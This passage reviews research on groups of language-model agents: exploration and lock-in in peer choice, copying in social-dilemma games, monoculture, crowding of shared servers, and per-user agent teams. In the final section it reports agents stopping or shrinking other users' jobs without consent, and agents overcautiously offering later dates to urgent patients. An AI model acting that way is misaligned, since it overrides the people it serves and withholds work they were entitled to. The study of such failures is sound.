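A follow-up test with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 gives more detail on where Qwen fails. It counts a run as locked in if the agent chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

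| How the agent chose | Runs locked in on the worse peer | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen with the record only | 50% | 20.0 |
| Qwen with the UCB formula in its prompt | 23% | 13.5 |
| Qwen with UCB scores from a calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB without a language model | 0% | 9.8 |

(With a gap of 0.2, an agent can lose at most 10 in 50 rounds, so either these runs were longer or the regret scale is different.)

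An agent that picked a peer at random and never switched would also lock in on the worse one in 50% of runs. For a greedy agent that starts by trying each peer once, the method used earlier gives a rate between 26% and 32%, so Qwen did worse than the greedy rule. Qwen followed UCB scores when it received them, so its difficulty was in computing the scores, not in accepting advice to explore.

### A remedy that takes the choice away from the model

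The remedy of Choi and colleagues, MACE, lets an algorithm choose the peer while the language model does everything else. The algorithm is LinUCB, a form of UCB for arms with measurable features. MACE describes each possible pairing of an agent and a peer with nine numbers:

- three for how much the peer's last answer differs in wording from the agent's own
- three for how much it differs from everyone's answers
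- the peer's average past reward
- the number of the discussion round
- a constant.

LinUCB estimates a peer's reward as a weighted sum of these numbers and adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent consults that peer in similar circumstances. If the constant were the only feature, the bonus after n tries would be α/√(1 + n), where α sets the amount of exploration. It would shrink much as in ordinary UCB, from α/2 after 3 tries to α/10 after 99.

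The reward is the average of the score of the agent's answer after the consultation and the change in that score. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, an agent that goes from wrong to right earns 1, one that stays right earns 0.5, and one that goes from right to wrong earns −0.5. MACE therefore requires the correct answers during learning.

Choi and colleagues tested MACE on two kinds of groups. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two documents, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received one of ten passages, only two of which were relevant. On Math500, a set of hard mathematics problems, the group consisted of GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Agents answered alone, then consulted one peer per round and revised their answers. MACE learned on half of the questions and used fixed weights on the other half. The table gives the average percentage of correct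 answers after the last round.

| Choice of peer | HotpotQA, learning | HotpotQA, fixed weights | Math500, learning | Math500, fixed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACE | 31.3 | 26.9 | 64.5 | 68.3 |
| Model told to balance exploration and exploitation | 22.6 | 24.3 | 61.8 | 60.3 |
| Random | 27.3 | 23.8 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Always the same neighbor | 27.0 | 24.7 | 59.9 | 54.2 |

The prompted agents had the same features and records as MACE. They did worse than random choice on HotpotQA during the learning phase and on a second multi-document test. On the second test, they answered 12.3% of questions correctly, compared with 16.2% for randomly paired agents and 18.2% for MACE, which used its weights from HotpotQA. On the mathematics problems, however, prompting beat random choice.

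The HotpotQA result is weak evidence about lock-in. The experimenters redistributed the passages among the agents for every question, so an agent's past success was a poor predictor of whether it had the right passage now. MACE's advantage over random choice must come mostly from comparing the current answers. Measuring how much its exploration bonus contributes would require testing MACE without the bonus.

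The agents' accuracy also changed as they learned. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions when it chose its own peers. Choi and colleagues treat this as commitment to an arbitrary early favorite. But Qwen was the best of the other three at the start, with 35% correct against 28% for Llama and 10% for Mistral. By the last round, Mistral had risen to 47% by consulting others, while Qwen was at 33%. GPT-5 may have started with the best peer and missed Mistral's improvement, rather than settling on a bad choice through early bad luck.

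Choi and colleagues also prove that if expected rewards are exactly a fixed weighted sum of the features, MACE's regret grows no faster than about √T · log T over T rounds. They construct a case in which the regret of greedy choice grows linearly with T, for the reason given in the section on lock-in.

### When agents see what others did

Agents that see one another's choices may copy them, which can help or hurt. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran 1,080 episodes of six games. In each episode, ten identical Qwen2.5-7B agents played 20 rounds. By default, an agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round. The experimenters added links that each showed one agent the past actions of another. With 90 links, every agent saw the past actions of all the others.

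The table shows the group's total reward, discounted by 5% per round and averaged over 12 runs. The last column is the rank correlation between reward and the number of links across all the levels tested.

| Game | No links | 90 links | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery: an untried arm is better than the safe one | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
| Coordination: numbers must add up to a hidden target | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
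| Stag hunt: a joint hunt pays only if all ten join | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods: contributions help the group but not the giver | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Public goods that pay only above a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| El Farol: the bar is worth visiting only if uncrowded | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

More observation helped when the action that agents tended to copy was also good for the group. In the discovery game, the untried arm pays 16 after costs and the safe arm pays 10, so the best possible total is about 2,053. The group earned 89% of that with no links and 99% with all links. The untried arm pays the same amount every time, so one try reveals its value. The game therefore tests how fast a discovery spreads and cannot produce lock-in from unlucky results.

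In the public goods game, the experimenters multiplied each contributed token by five and split the result equally among all ten agents, so the contributor got back half a token and the group gained four. Based on the totals, agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens per round without links and about 6 with all links. In the El Farol game, the group did poorly even without links. It would have earned about 820 in total if six agents had gone to the bar every round. With full observation, it earned 125, roughly what it would have earned if everyone had stayed home every round.

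Ilami and Heydari checked directly whether agents copied their peers by comparing each agent's next action with the previous actions of the peers it could see and the peers it could not. In the public goods game, an agent contributed about 3.8 more tokens when its visible peers had contributed 10 more on average, other things being equal. Agents also moved toward visible peers in four other games, but away from them in El Farol.

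That check shows that observation influences the agents' choices, but their motive is less clear. An agent that sees low contributions may copy them, or it may refuse to support others who don't contribute. Both responses lower the group's reward in the same way. In the stag hunt, these agents behaved differently from the independent learners in the section on team games. Joining the hunt is a bad choice against random partners, but the prompt explained that everyone gains if all join, and the agents mostly joined even without links.

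With 40 links, their arrangement mattered only in the three games where observation did harm. In all three, agents did worst in a network of two tight clusters joined by a single bridge, earning between 13% and 33% less than in the best network. In the public goods game, agents earned 6,189 in the clustered network, compared with 8,870 in one with highly connected hubs.

The study used only one small model, and Ilami and Heydari do not claim that other models would behave the same way. They also adjusted the games in pilot runs so that information could help or hurt. The difference between the two groups of three games has a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible for a comparison of that size.

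### Copies that give the same answer

Agents that reason alike can choose the same action without seeing one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people open questions such as "name a city" or "name a color". They measured how often two independent copies of a model gave the same answer, and how often two people did.

| Instruction | Copies of a model | People |
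| --- | --- | --- |
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 4% |

Copies are therefore very good at choosing the same option and poor at choosing different ones. Two players choosing letters of the alphabet uniformly at random would match only 4% of the time. The models' written reasoning often contained the right idea, to pick something obscure, but copies tended to pick the same obscure thing.

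When told to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, but copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time. Ballestero and colleagues lowered the match rate by pairing different models, by raising the randomness of the output, or by having a model list many answers and then pick one at random. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy had little effect. Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025, so newer models are not included.

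In a repeated game, agents could in principle use the results of earlier rounds to spread out. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) tested this with the minority game, a relative of El Farol. In each round, 11 agents choose one of two sides. Those on the less crowded side gain 1 and the rest lose 1, so at most five can win. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

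A single Pro agent scored 0.11 more per round than the Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents, the advantage was gone, and with six, the Pro agents scored 0.33 less per round than the others. When all 11 were Pro agents, each lost 0.40 per round on average. Players who tossed coins would each lose about 0.25 per round.

Chong and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose a weaker agent picks a predictable side with probability ½ + ε, and a stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. If the stronger agents make up a share f of the group, the two pulls cancel when 2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f, which gives

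f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Above this share, the stronger agents create the crowding they were trying to avoid. Estimates of ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737 give an f* of 0.14, which is between one and two agents out of 11. The measured advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13.

The reversal does not prove that Pro agents were predicting the weaker ones. Six Pro agents out of 11 are the majority whichever side they all choose, so any shared rule that led them to the same side could have caused it. Each setting also had only one to three runs. Giving every agent a private random number reduced the similarity between Pro agents in two of three settings but did not restore their advantage. Few choices followed the number.

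### Finding a recovered server, then crowding it

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses more recent models in an experiment that separates failure to explore from crowding. Each of 16 agents had one job to complete within four rounds. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then process six per round. The status report was always two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered. An agent whose request failed could try again in the next round.

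To test exploration alone, a program made the first two rounds of choices, sending everybody to B. Then 12 agents running GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 chose freely. When the agents were not told that a server could recover, none tried A in 1,152 decisions, even with a reminder in the prompt that the report was old. This resembles lock-in because nobody collects the result that would correct the record. But the cause was an outdated report, not bad luck, and the report would have updated by itself.

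The effect of a 69-word note explaining that A could recover depended on the layout of the report. With a compact report, about 1% of agents tried A. When the report marked each server's values as delayed and gave the time of each observation, 58% of Luna agents and 99% of Haiku agents tried it.

In the next test, all agents saw a record of a successful request to A as evidence that A was working. Nine jobs remained for one final round, in which A could complete six and B two. The group would complete eight jobs if seven agents chose A and two chose B, but six if all nine chose A. If the agents cannot coordinate and each chooses A independently with the same probability, the best probability is about 74%, which gives 7.40 completed jobs on average.

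None of the five models reached that figure. Nearly all agents on Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 chose A, and each group completed about six jobs. Agents on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs. Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine agents were still waiting did not stop the crowding.

Copying cannot explain this, because the agents chose at the same time and saw identical prompts. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often a model chose each server in 11 batches and used those frequencies to predict the number of jobs completed in the twelfth. Where choices varied, the predictions were off by only 0.056 jobs on average, as if each agent had chosen independently from the same uneven distribution.

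The experimenters then gave agents numbers between 0 and 1 without saying what they were for. The table shows the jobs completed in the final round. The last two columns use the same prompts and differ only in the grouping.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
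| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol agents applied a threshold to their number. In an earlier round of tests, none of them chose B when their number was below 0.7, and two thirds did when it was higher. Giving agents different numbers therefore split the group, much as Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's fixed random seeds do, while giving them all the same number sent some whole groups to B. Haiku and Luna agents mostly ignored the number. Telling agents to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise raised Haiku and Sol to 7.46 jobs, but Luna did not follow this rule reliably.

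Crowding onto A wasted no capacity when only six jobs remained, or when agents had two rounds left instead of one, because A could then serve everyone.

People seem to spread out more easily than language-model agents do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and agents chose routes after receiving warnings about traffic. Of 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per trip, but no agent did. In one mixed group, people averaged 44 minutes and agents averaged 80.

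### One agent per user

These games are much simpler than the work people delegate to agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in four more realistic environments. In each scenario, several users' requests compete for a limited resource. The study compared a single agent that serves every user, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. In most teams, the agents could message one another.

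The largest gap appeared when 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for running jobs overnight. Scores are percentages of the best possible plan's value.

| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, so the number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. This looks like free-riding, but agents could also have been waiting for someone else to set priorities or holding back to leave others some of the budget. Agents on GPT-5.6 and Qwen models often interfered instead, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher.

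Adding a leader, an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others, improved the Claude teams at every size. When the experimenters also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. The leader decided whose jobs came first, which the teams had failed to do on their own. The same problem appeared when four users wanted code changes merged before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value and coordinators about 92%. Telling agents the order of priority and having a leader drop the last change brought teams to 97%.

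In a clinic with a full calendar, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded in 57% of cases and the coordinator in 93%. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% and the coordinator in 85%. On four of the five models, teams without direct messages did as well as or better than teams with them, though they still shared patient notes. Agents often had the facts but offered an alternative or a later date. With stricter instructions to book a same-day visit, Opus 5 teams reached 95% across all scenarios, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator did not receive those instructions, so part of the original gap probably reflects how cautiously each agent acted rather than a failure to coordinate.

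The clearest cause emerged when personal assistants arranged group meals, restaurant bookings and trips. The agent placing the order often did so before receiving a relevant request. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as teams did. Among episodes with an order, someone sent the request to the ordering agent in 94% to 99%, but the agent received it before ordering in only 47% to 67%.

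Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes. Opus 5 teams honored the request in 46% of plain reruns and in 73% of reruns where the software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. When only one designated agent could place the order, they honored it in 47%, no better than in plain reruns.
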